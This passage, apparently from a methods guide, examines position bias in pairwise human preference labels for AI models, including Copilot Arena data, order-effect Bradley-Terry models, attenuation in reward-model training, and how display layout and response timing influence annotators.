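Copilot Arena users press Tab to accept the top completion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Programmers already use Tab to accept the single suggestion shown by ordinary coding assistants. Chi and colleagues found that users took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion and nine seconds to choose the bottom one. Six seconds is too long for a reflex, so the easier key is probably not the whole explanation. But users could read one short completion in that time, so the delay doesn't show that they read both.

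The times fit a simple account in which people start reading at the top and many stop there. Chi and colleagues also compared decision times with the similarity of the two completions. When users chose the second completion, they took longer if the two were alike, as people would if they were looking for differences. There was no such slowdown when users chose the first, and many of them may never have compared the two. Because users made these choices themselves, the differences suggest a mechanism but don't prove it.

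Reading order alone would not favour the top completion if everyone read to the end and weighed both equally. One reason to stop early is what psychologists call satisficing, taking the first option that is good enough. Arena's early data allow a rough test of this idea, because they show how two models fared in each position:

| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
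| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% |
| Difference | 1.7 points | 10.6 points |

Sonnet, the stronger model, had a clear lead when its response appeared at the bottom but hardly any when it appeared at the top. Arena called this surprising and was still looking for the reason.

Strict satisficing predicts the opposite. Quality should matter more at the top because users always read that completion. Suppose users accept the top completion if it is good enough, otherwise read the bottom one, and go on typing if neither is good enough. Suppose also that a strong model's completions are good enough 80% of the time, a weak model's 60%, and their opponents' 70%. Among the displays that end in a vote, the strong model then wins 85% from the top and the weak one 68%, a gap of 17 points. From the bottom they win 26% and 20%, a gap of about five points.

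A fixed bonus for the top position does not fit the data either. If users read both completions and the easier key always added the same amount to the log-odds, Sonnet's lead in log-odds would be the same in both positions. Based on its lead at the bottom, it would then have won about 92% of the time from the top, but it won 86.7%.

The figures fit better if users treat the top completion as a default and switch when they notice something they prefer in the bottom one. How often the bottom completion wins then depends mostly on its own quality and little on the quality of the top one. Alternatively, a bad completion at the top may make users ignore both suggestions and keep typing, so no vote is recorded. The quality of the top completion would then seem unimportant in the remaining votes. Comparing how often users ignore both suggestions when each model is on top could distinguish the two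 explanations.

Recency, a tendency to favour whatever one read last, would have the opposite effect. It clearly does not dominate in Copilot Arena. It could matter more when annotators have to finish one response before they see the next, and less when both stay on the screen and they can look back. Koo and colleagues' interface was well suited to testing for recency, because each answer was behind a button and the instructions told workers to open A and then B. A majority of double choices for B would therefore suggest recency, and a majority for A would suggest a lasting first impression. The published score does not show which position received more double choices.

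Annotators who see little difference between two responses may also use position to choose. A larger position effect among close pairs doesn't prove this, because the same shift in log-odds changes the chance of winning more when the responses are evenly matched. Suppose being first adds 0.12 to a response's log-odds of winning and being second subtracts 0.12. If two responses are equally good, each wins 53% of the time when first and 47% when second, a position effect of six points. For a response that would otherwise win 88% of the time, the effect is only 2.5 points.

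The best direct evidence on close pairs concerns an AI judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4's position bias was most noticeable when the models were closely matched and could almost disappear when one was much better. For people, the Copilot Arena timings are some evidence against close calls as the main explanation for position bias. If users had compared two similar completions, had no preference and pressed Tab, they should also have taken longer to choose the first completion when the pair was similar.

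A tie button lets annotators avoid choosing between responses. In Chatbot Arena, 44% of votes between versions of the same model end without a winner, compared with 35% between unrelated models, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Copilot Arena had no button for "equally good", so users who liked both completions had to choose one, and users who liked neither had to keep typing.

### Why the sizes differ so much

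Copilot Arena differs from the other studies in several ways. Its users are trying to finish a piece of code, and they vote by accepting a suggestion. If the first suggestion works, they gain nothing from reading the second. Watts and colleagues' annotators were paid to judge, spent about five minutes on each item and had to explain every choice aloud, which is hard to do without reading both answers. They could also call a tie, and three of them judged each comparison.

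The measured position effect also depends on which models are compared. Watts and colleagues compared every model with every other, from GPT-4o down to small models that had no special training in Indian languages. Many of those pairs must have been easy to judge, and swapping the order rarely changes the verdict on an easy pair. Reward-model data often pair two answers from the same model, which are much closer in quality. The same annotators might well show a larger position effect on such pairs, even if they worked just as carefully.

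Because all these conditions varied together, we can't tell from these studies how much each one contributed. An experiment inside Copilot Arena could isolate the effect of the keystroke by assigning Tab to the bottom completion for a random half of users and changing nothing else. If the top completion's share fell from about 86% to 60% among those users, the key would account for a large part of the effect. Researchers could also measure how many annotators vote without looking at the second response by hiding each response behind a button, as Koo and colleagues did, and logging when annotators open it.

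For the same reason, a collector should not rely on a figure from another project. The 86% comes from a tool in which people accept code while they work, and the 90% consistency comes from paid judges, with ties allowed and votes decided by majority. A pilot with a few hundred of the collector's own pairs, shown in both orders on the real interface, is a better guide than either number.

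## Estimating preferences from position-randomized labels

When positions are randomized, the simplest way to estimate preferences is to ignore position and let its effect average out. This favors no response, but it makes differences between responses look smaller than they are, and a strong position effect makes many of the labels uninformative. Adding one term for position to the Bradley-Terry model restores the differences to their true size and recovers some of the lost information, provided that position shifts every comparison by the same amount. Copilot Arena's figures suggest that the shift may vary between comparisons.

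### The order-effect Bradley-Terry model

The order-effect Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds that item *i* beats item *j* to

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = s_i - s_j + a\,b .$$

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of responses *i* and *j*, *a* is +1 if *i* appears first and −1 if it appears second, and *b* is the order effect. A positive *b* means annotators favour the first position. When two responses are equally good, the first wins with probability σ(*b*), so *b* is 0.12 if the first response wins 53% of the time and 1.815 if it wins 86% of the time.

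Davidson and Beaver proposed this model in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give it in its original form, which multiplies the strength of the first item by a factor γ:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma\,\pi_i}{\gamma\,\pi_i+\pi_j}\qquad\text{when } i \text{ is first.}$$

The two versions are equivalent, with π = *e*ˢ and γ = *e*ᵇ. At 86%, being first multiplies a response's odds of winning by about six compared with a neutral position. Statisticians use the same term for home advantage in sport and for White's advantage in chess. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the term as α/2, so his α is twice the *b* used here. Published order effects therefore have to be converted to the same scale before they can be compared.

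Fitting the model means finding scores that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. When the model includes an order effect, the expected number of wins for the first position must also equal the actual number. Standard software can fit the model, including the R package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025).

For the Copilot Arena leaderboard, Chi and colleagues ran a logistic regression that predicts whether the top completion wins, with +1 for the model on top and −1 for the model below. In that coding, *b* is the regression's intercept. They fitted the regression without an intercept, which fixes *b* at zero, so adding the term would take one change of setting. *LLMAdBench* includes an order term in its analysis of human votes, together with a term for ties.

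Cai and colleagues model a separate order effect for each AI judge but none for the human annotators. Omitting the human order effect probably does little harm in their largest dataset, a sample from Chatbot Arena. The human labels there split 2,771 to 2,659 between the responses listed as *a* and *b*. If those letters stand for screen positions and the order was random, the human order effect was about 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.05. The same omission would be harmful in data like Copilot Arena's.

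### When the order effect can be separated from the scores

Suppose a collector compares model A with B and with C, and always shows A first. If A wins often, the reason could be its quality or its position. Raising A's score by 0.4 and lowering the first-position effect *b* by 0.4 leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so collecting more of these labels cannot separate quality from position.

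Cai and colleagues proved that the labels can separate the position effect *b* from the items' scores exactly when two conditions hold. In a graph with a point for each item and a line for each comparison, the lines must connect all the items, directly or through others. To determine *b*, some round trip along the lines must also have a nonzero total, counting +1 for each step from the item shown first to the one shown second and −1 for each step the other way.

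The table illustrates this with three items. AB means that A appeared first and B second, and *L* is the log-odds that the first item wins.

| Comparisons | Round trip | Total | *b* equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, AC | None | – | Cannot be determined |
| AB, BC, CA | A → B → C → A | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | (*L*_AB + *L*_BC + *L*_CA) / 3 |
| AB, BC, AC | A → B → C → A | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | *L*_AB + *L*_BC − *L*_AC |
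| AB, BA, BC | A → B → A | 1 + 1 = 2 | (*L*_AB + *L*_BA) / 2 |

In the second row, the scores are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.7 for C, and *b* is 0.4. The log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are therefore 0.7, 1.3 and −0.8. Adding them cancels the scores and leaves 1.2, which is three times *b*.

In the third row, the labels still determine *b* even though A always appears first and C always second. But that estimate relies heavily on the model. If people's preferences between A, B and C don't follow a single score, the discrepancy biases the estimate of *b*. The estimate in the last row doesn't have this weakness because it uses a single pair in both orders.

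Larger designs can fail even when they contain round trips. If a company always puts its two new models on the left against two old ones, and never compares the new models with each other, a trip through all four counts +1, −1, +1 and −1. These sum to zero, so the position effect cancels out and can't be estimated. Choosing the order by coin flip avoids the problem, because some pair soon appears in both orders.

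Even when the condition holds, a small dataset may give no finite estimate. Butler and Whelan note that in the model without an order term, the estimates are infinite if the items can be divided into two groups and one group won every comparison with the other. With an order term, the estimate of *b* is also infinite if the first position wins every time. When Cai and colleagues scored 20 models from Chatbot Arena using human labels alone, 800 was the smallest sample size that always gave finite scores. A penalty on large scores, such as the one in Copilot Arena's regression, keeps the estimates finite.

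The same reasoning explains why position is easier to correct for than length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a model in which each response has its own score and another coefficient represents the judge's preference for wordiness. Adding a multiple of each response's wordiness to its score, and subtracting the same multiple from the coefficient, changes no prediction. On 48 sets of comparisons by AI judges, every value of the coefficient fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Xu and colleagues could estimate the coefficient only after presenting the same content in both a terse and an elaborate version. The effect of position can be estimated without rewriting responses, because the same response can appear first in one comparison and second in another. The problem is milder for the length adjustment on Chatbot Arena,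 because it scores models, and each model's answers vary in length. That adjustment still doesn't explain what causes longer answers to win.

### What averaging over both orders leaves behind

Suppose response *a* is better than *b* by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Without a position effect, *a* would win 62.2% of the time. With Copilot Arena's order effect of 1.815, it wins 91.0% of the time when shown first and 21.2% when shown second. A collector who shows both orders equally often and ignores position records a win rate of 56.1%. Converting that rate back to log-odds gives an estimated difference of 0.245, less than half the true value.

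This shrinkage, called attenuation, occurs because the logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. A strong position effect moves the win rates for both orders onto the flatter parts, where a difference in quality changes them less. Randomization can't prevent this, but it does stop position from favouring either response on average. Two equally good responses still average 50%, and Cai and colleagues proved that under this model the better response always averages above 50%.

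Attenuation means that a collector needs more labels to detect a small difference. Let *w* be the share of wins that the first position gets between equally good responses. A small difference in scores then changes the win rate by *w*(1 − *w*) times that difference, compared with a quarter of it when there is no position effect. An analysis with an order term can predict part of the variation between labels from position, which leaves a variance of *w*(1 − *w*) per label. An analysis that ignores position has to treat all of that variation as noise, with a variance of one quarter. Compared with labels that have no position effect, the number needed therefore grows by a factor of

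$$\frac{1}{4w(1-w)}\ \text{ with an order term, and }\ \left(\frac{1}{4w(1-w)}\right)^{2}\ \text{ without one.}$$

| First position's share between equals | Order effect *b* | Remaining size of a small difference | Labels needed with an order term | Labels needed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 99.6% | 1.00 times | 1.01 times |
| 60% | 0.41 | 96% | 1.04 times | 1.09 times |
| 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 1.19 times | 1.42 times |
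| 86% | 1.82 | 48% | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |

When one position receives 53% of the labels, the order effect barely increases the number of labels needed. When it receives 86%, detecting the 53% win rate of RSI Arena's top model, which would normally take 2,200 labels, takes about 4,600 if the analysis includes a term for presentation order and 9,500 if it doesn't.

The last column assumes that a coin flip set each order. If the collector instead balanced the orders exactly within each pair of models, the plain win rate is about as precise as the order-effect estimate when the models are nearly equal, because each model appears equally often in the favoured position. But the usual formula for the win rate's margin of error doesn't account for the balancing. If the response in the favoured position wins 86% of the time, the formula gives an interval 1.44 times as wide as it should be.

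For Copilot Arena, a constant order effect of 1.815 would mean that the leaderboard gaps are about half their real size. The published scores run from 0.07 for the best model to −0.15 for the worst, a range of 0.22. Adding the intercept would widen the range to roughly 0.45 without changing the expected ranking, and would reduce uncertainty by about as much as doubling the number of votes.

Ignoring position causes another problem. Cai and colleagues proved that win rates averaged over both orders generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores, even if the annotators' underlying preferences do. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and *b* is again 1.815. After averaging, A beats B 62.5% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Scores that match these two rates predict that A beats C 73.6% of the time, but the actual average is 76.2%, because averaging shrinks the one-point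 gaps by 49% and the two-point gap by only 42%.

Cai and colleagues point out that the best-fitting scores may still be a good approximation. With a *b* of 0.12, the same mismatch is about 0.01 percentage points. The mismatch matters when position has a strong effect and the items differ a lot in quality. In that case, an analyst who finds that votes violate the one-score rule should add an order term before concluding that people's preferences are inconsistent.

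### Whether one order effect is enough

All these corrections assume that being first adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison. Arena's early figures for two models in Copilot Arena allow a rough test. If a model wins with probability *p*₁ from the top and *p*₂ from the bottom, its implied order effect is

$$b=\tfrac12\big[\operatorname{logit}(p_1)-\operatorname{logit}(p_2)\big].$$

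Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of its comparisons when shown at the top and 23.4% when shown at the bottom, which gives a *b* of 1.53. Gemini Flash won 85.0% and 12.8%, which gives 1.83. With nine models and about 10,000 votes, each model would have taken part in about 2,200 comparisons, and the difference of 0.30 would be about 3.5 standard errors if all votes were independent. The evidence is weaker than that because the votes came from 833 users, many of whom voted repeatedly, and the two models didn't necessarily face the same opponents, but it still counts against a single *b* for all models.

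A different explanation is that some users never read the second completion. Suppose a share *u* always accepts the top one, and everyone else reads both and has no position bias. If those who read both choose a model with probability *q*, it wins with probability *u* + (1 − *u*)*q* from the top and (1 − *u*)*q* from the bottom. Improving the model therefore raises its win rate by the same number of percentage points in both positions, whereas under a constant shift it raises the log-odds of winning by the same amount in both.

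Neither prediction matches the figures. Sonnet's lead over Gemini Flash is 1.7 percentage points at the top and 10.6 at the bottom, or 0.14 and 0.73 in log-odds. Combining the two explanations doesn't match them either, because whatever share of users skips the second completion, the remaining users would need a larger order effect for Gemini Flash than for Sonnet. The position effect seems to depend on the completions themselves, unless the pattern comes from users who ignored both suggestions and so cast no vote.

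Comparing the two models shows how much a correction depends on the mechanism, even though neither fits Copilot Arena. The table sets both models so that users choose the first of two equally good responses 86% of the time. In the mixture model, this requires 72% of users to skip the second response.

| | Constant shift of 1.815 | 72% never read the second response |
|---|---|---|
| First position's share between equals | 86% | 86% |
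| Average win rate of a response that is better by 0.5 | 56.1% | 53.4% |
| Difference estimated with an order term | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Labels needed near equality, with an order term | 2.1 times | 6.1 times |
| Wins for a terrible response that appears first | 10% | 73% |

The order-effect model recovers the true difference of 0.5 only if the position effect is a constant shift. If most users never read the second response, the model's estimate is 0.29, and calling it "corrected for position" would be misleading.

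Showing one pair in both orders can't reveal which mechanism is at work, because it yields only two win rates and either mechanism can reproduce them exactly. The last row of the table suggests a better test, which is to put an obviously worse response (by 4 on the log-odds scale) first in a small share of comparisons. This response should rarely win if annotators read both, so if it wins most of the time, many annotators are not reading the second response.

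More flexible models allow the order effect to vary. Butler and Whelan describe one that gives each item two scores, one for each position. Sonnet would then lead Gemini Flash by 0.14 in the top position and 0.73 in the bottom position, and ranking the two would require deciding how to combine those numbers, whose midpoint is 0.44. Using two scores per item nearly doubles the number of parameters, so the model needs far more data. Butler and Whelan note that a single order effect is often consistent with the data, but that there may be too few data to show otherwise.

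Glickman instead lets the order effect change with the average strength of the two competitors. He developed the model for chess, reasoning that strong players make better use of the White pieces, but the evidence from 11,802 decisive games between tournament players was inconclusive. In Copilot Arena the relationship would run the other way, with a smaller order effect for the stronger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

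For ranking, one shared order effect may be enough if the orders are balanced. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) keeps a single term for this reason, even though its AI judge had different position biases on different features. In a balanced design, an error in the order effect *b* raises an item's expected wins in one order and lowers them by about the same amount in the other, so it barely changes the scores. These changes nearly cancel only when the order effect is small. With an order effect as large as Copilot Arena's, attenuation would still be uneven, and a small difference would keep 59% of its size where *b* is 1.53 but 48% where it is 1.83.

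In a harder simulated case, Cai and colleagues showed one fixed item of each pair first 75% of the time and let the order effect vary from pair to pair. Their analysis still assumed a single order effect for each judge. As the effect's standard deviation across pairs rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between their estimated ranking and the true one fell from 0.97 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 they got from 800 human labels alone. But they drew the variation at random for each pair. If the order effect is instead tied to particular models, as it may be in Copilot Arena, and the orders are unbalanced, the error can favour those models.

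### What a reward model learns from these labels

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model is logistic regression on differences in reward. A standard reward model scores each response separately and receives no information about where the response appeared on the annotator's screen.

If positions are randomized, the reward model can't learn to prefer responses that tended to appear first, because no feature of the text predicts position. The position effect instead adds noise to the labels. Suppose the better response in a pair would win 88% of the time without a position effect. With an order effect of 1.815, it wins only 76% of the time averaged over both orders, so the share of labels favouring the worse response doubles from 12% to 24%. With an order effect small enough that the first position gets 53% of choices, that share rises by less than a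 tenth of a percentage point.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training would bring the difference in reward close to the log-odds of these averaged labels. The reward model would still rank the two responses correctly, but it would learn a difference of 1.17 instead of 2, or 0.245 instead of 0.5. If a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, the scale makes no difference. But reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so smaller rewards have less influence unless the developer rescales them.

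Rescaling can't fix attenuation that varies between types of prompt. Suppose annotators read both answers when they are short, but often skip the second when they are long. Two pairs with the same true difference of 0.5 could then have learned differences of about 0.5 for the short answers and 0.25 or less for the long ones. The reward model would understate quality differences on prompts with long answers, even though the collector randomized every position correctly.

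If the collector stored the positions, a developer can include the order effect in training by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})+a\,b\big),$$

where *a* is +1 if the chosen response appeared first and −1 if it appeared second. The developer learns *b* together with the network and drops it when scoring new responses. This uses one extra parameter and, if the shift is constant, removes the attenuation. A label that goes against the favoured position then has more influence on the reward than one that goes along with it, as it should, since it is better evidence of a real preference.

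Some reward models read both responses together and output a verdict, so their input has an order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on a test of instruction following with the responses in one order and 29.6 in another. If a developer trains such a model on responses in the order the annotators saw, the model can learn the annotators' position bias directly. Shuffling the input order independently of the screen order prevents that, but the noise in the labels remains.

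### Choosing an analysis

An order term is a sensible default whenever positions are recorded. It adds one parameter, gives an estimate of the position effect and changes the scores little when that effect is small. In a balanced study where the first position is chosen less than 60% of the time, omitting the term is equivalent to losing less than 5% of the labels. The term matters much more when the orders are unbalanced. In one test on AI judges, Cai and colleagues kept all comparisons in one fixed order but only 5% of the swapped copies. Their estimates with an order term stayed stable, while the accuracy of a pooled analysis that ignored order fell sharply.

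Reweighting is an alternative for unbalanced data that makes no assumption about the form of the position effect. The analyst computes the win rate separately for each order and averages the two with equal weight. Suppose models A and B are equally good, A appeared first in 75% of the comparisons, and the first position wins 86% of the time. A's raw win rate is then 68%, while its reweighted rate is 50%. To match the precision of an even split, a 75–25 split needs a third more labels, and a 95–5 split needs more than five times as many. If A always appeared first, reweighting is impossible. The reweighted rate is still an average over both orders, so it has the same attenuation as the rate from a balanced study.

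Collecting both orders of the same pair is worth the extra labels when the position effect is strong or differs between pairs, or when each pair's own label has to be right. If two annotators judge a pair independently in opposite orders, the analyst can look only at the pairs on which they agree. Under the order-effect model, the odds that they agree on *a* and not on *b* are

$$e^{(s_a-s_b)+b}\times e^{(s_a-s_b)-b}=e^{2(s_a-s_b)},$$

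where the *b* in the exponents is the order effect. It cancels completely, even if it differs from pair to pair, as long as the two annotators share it. In the earlier example, with a true difference of 0.5 and an order effect of 1.815, the two annotators agree on only 26% of pairs. Among those, the better response wins 73% of the time. That corresponds to log-odds of 1.0, and halving it gives the true difference.

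This method discards about three quarters of the pairs in that example, and it fails if many annotators never read the second response. If 72% of them skip it, the estimate is 0.29 again. No calculation can recover a preference between two responses from people who read only one, so in that case the collector has to change the rating interface.

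## Choosing how the responses are displayed

Whether annotators read both responses depends partly on how the screen presents them. The display can also give one response an advantage. Randomizing the order balances an advantage tied to position, such as the easier key for the top completion in Copilot Arena, because each response is equally likely to get it. Randomizing can't remove an advantage tied to the response itself, such as a shorter wait for one model's output, because the response keeps that advantage wherever it appears.

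### Side by side, stacked or one after the other

When two responses are side by side, annotators can go back and forth to compare them. Neither response is above the other, but people who read from left to right will probably still start on the left. Two columns need a wide screen, and a phone may put one response below the other instead, so the software should log which layout each annotator saw.

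Stacking works well for short texts such as code completions. Chi and colleagues modelled their layout on Git Diff, a familiar tool that shows two versions of code one above the other. They also made the two completions look alike by repeating the whole first line in grey in the top completion. Coding assistants normally print only the new part of a line in grey, but this made the top completion partly grey and the bottom one entirely grey, which confused pilot users.

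A vertical list can also suggest a ranking. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's coding assistant, participants believed that the tool ranked its suggestions and that the top one had to be closest to what they wanted. If Copilot Arena's users assumed the same, they had a reason to favour the top completion besides reading order and the Tab key. An on-screen note that the order is random might help.

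Showing the responses one after the other ensures that the second one at least appears on screen before the vote. But annotators then have to remember the first response unless they can go back to it. They also read the first with nothing to compare it with, and the second with the first in mind. Randomizing the order gives each response the same chance of coming first, but annotators still judge the two under different conditions.

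A collector can also show each response alone, ask for a score, and treat the response with the higher score as preferred. This removes position on the screen as a cause of the label. But the label then comes from two separate judgments, and people may judge a response differently when they can't see the other one.

### Judging responses alone or together

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of judging translations of news articles. In the first, professional translators saw one translation at a time and marked the location, type and severity of each error, which produced a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The same three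 annotators judged each article in all three ways.

The agreement figures in the table are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
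| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Agreement rose most when annotators compared two translations and also marked the errors. Choosing between two translations without marking errors is closest to an ordinary preference label. Its main advantage was speed, and it improved agreement by only about 0.02 in one language pair and less than 0.01 in the other.

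Ties were rarest when annotators saw one translation at a time. Two equally good translations often get different scores because an annotator marks an error in one and overlooks the same error in the other. Converting these scores into preference labels therefore records such oversights as preferences.

Song and colleagues measured the slips directly by checking how consistently annotators marked an error that two translations shared. Consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English, and from 45% to 79% for English to German, when annotators saw the two translations side by side. But it also rose by 20 and 18 points for pairs that annotators never saw together. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards overall. Practice could also have contributed, because the single-translation judgments date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from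 2024. The additional gain for pairs shown together, about 21 and 16 points, is harder to explain by practice.

In Chinese to English, annotators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side (3,027 instead of 2,120), even though the total number of errors they marked fell by about a quarter. Some of these were errors that annotators had just put in a different category before. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that annotators had not marked when they saw the translation alone. In English to German, the number of major accuracy errors barely changed.

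The display made little difference to the ranking of translation systems. In nine of ten pairs, the same system ranked higher under all three methods. In the tenth, the plain choice reversed the order, but the margin was not statistically significant. A developer who trains a reward model on individual labels therefore has more reason to care about the display than one who only ranks models.

### How seeing both can reverse a preference

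Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people see the options together and separate evaluation when they see them one at a time. In an experiment from Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and all of them stated the salary they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries:

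| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade was, but not whether 10 programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their ability to judge each quality at an average of 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. Students who saw one candidate therefore relied on the grade, while those who saw both could tell that 70 programs was far more than 10. The $2,000 gap among students who saw both was statistically weak by itself, but the change between the two conditions was very unlikely to be due to chance.

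Related experiments by Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one option sometimes valued the objectively smaller one more. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a replication with 403 participants in which this effect appeared in every repeated study, but the evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker.

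AI responses also have qualities that are hard to judge when a response is shown by itself. An answer about a medicine may look complete until the annotator sees another answer that mentions a dangerous interaction. Length may also be easier to judge by comparison, since few people know whether 300 words is long for a given question, but anyone can see which of two answers is longer. Side-by-side display could therefore help annotators notice omissions but strengthen a preference for length.

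Neither separate nor joint evaluation reveals the true preference. Separate evaluation is closer to the experience of chatbot users, who normally see one answer. Joint evaluation is more useful for teaching a reward model which answer leaves something out.

### Panes, labels and effort

Applying the same display rules to both responses can still treat them unequally. If each response has a scrolling pane with room for 250 words, annotators see all of a 200-word answer but only half of a 500-word one before scrolling. Randomizing the order doesn't help, because the longer answer is half hidden on whichever side it appears. Showing the full text avoids this, and where that is impractical, the software can log how far annotators scroll. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which collects votes on AI-written code, gives both responses identically formatted panels with code blocks that users can collapse. Users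 can also run the code, so they may judge what a program does without reading all of it.

Randomizing the order averages out the influence of labels such as "A" and "B" if they stay with the position, but not that of a label such as "new model", which stays with the response. The design of the interface can also reveal information about a model. Compar:IA displays a reasoning model's reasoning in a panel above its answer, so voters can tell that the model reasons even though its name is hidden.

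Both responses should be equally easy to choose, with one click on buttons of equal size and neither button selected in advance. If one button has to be easier to reach, which one it is should depend on its position on the screen rather than on the model that wrote the response.

### When the responses appear

Most chat sites stream a response, showing the text as the model writes it. On SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, both responses stream at the same time with the models' names hidden. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a long wait with deeper thinking, but adds that unmeasured factors could also explain the pattern.

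These loading times were not randomly assigned. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) tested a chat tool for online experiments and found that the wait depended mainly on the model and its provider. A model that reasons before answering takes longer and may also give a better answer. Longer answers also take more time to generate, and SEAL's users preferred longer answers. The left response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

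Scale AI added the difference in loading time to its Bradley-Terry regression, along with differences in length and formatting. This corrects for the wait only if slow and fast responses are equally good after accounting for the model, length and formatting. If extra reasoning improves an answer, the loading-time term removes some of that improvement from the model's score. When Scale AI added this term alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. Some of that drop may be a penalty for length, because that version of the regression had no separate length term.

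Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the wait. They used days on which a model's provider was congested, so that its answers on Compar:IA took longer than usual for their length. Across 80,205 votes with a winner, these delays did not detectably help a model win. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. If SEAL's users are similar, the slower responses there probably won because of what made them slow, not because of the wait itself.

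How the text appeared mattered far more. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, Compar:IA randomly chose whether to stream a new answer or reuse a stored one. Stored answers took a median of 0.3 seconds to appear in full, and new ones 4.3 seconds. Reusing a stored answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version of a text superficial or incorrect.

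Evidence is mixed on how the wait before an answer begins affects users' judgments. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to an assistant that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word. They rated its answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made animated characters seem less competent, and 31 of 54 participants favoured the fastest. A collector therefore can't reuse another project's correction for waiting time, and giving both responses the same timing is safer.

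| Display | Difference in timing that remains | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each response streams as soon as it can | Start, pace and finish | Annotators can read the faster one first |
| Both start once both models have begun | Pace and finish | A short wait for the slower start |
| Both appear in full once both are finished | None | The longest wait before any text appears |
| The software stores both and releases them at the same pace | The longer response finishes later | The wait depends on how much text it stores first |

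Compar:IA starts displaying both responses at the same time, while Copilot Arena shows neither until both are finished. If SEAL also waited for both, it would not need to correct for loading time, because the responses would appear together. Any improvement in the text from extra reasoning would still earn votes.

Holding the responses would mean fewer labels from slow pairs, as happened in Copilot Arena, and both responses would lose whatever appeal streaming gives them. In Compar:IA, a stored answer received fewer thumbs-up even beside another stored answer, though the drop was about half as large as beside a streamed one. But when both responses appear at once, neither has an advantage over the other.

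A collector could control the effect of streaming by releasing both responses at the same fixed speed. Tan and colleagues' software held back the model's text and released it at 25 tokens per second, however fast the model produced it. Compar:IA's developers also meant to release stored answers gradually, but a software fault cut the pauses short, so collectors may want to record how quickly text actually reaches the screen.

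### A response from the model already in use

SEAL's comparisons take place in the middle of conversations. One response comes from the model the user was already talking to, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model, and the other from a different model. Users can skip the comparison only before they see either response, so skipping can't depend on the responses.

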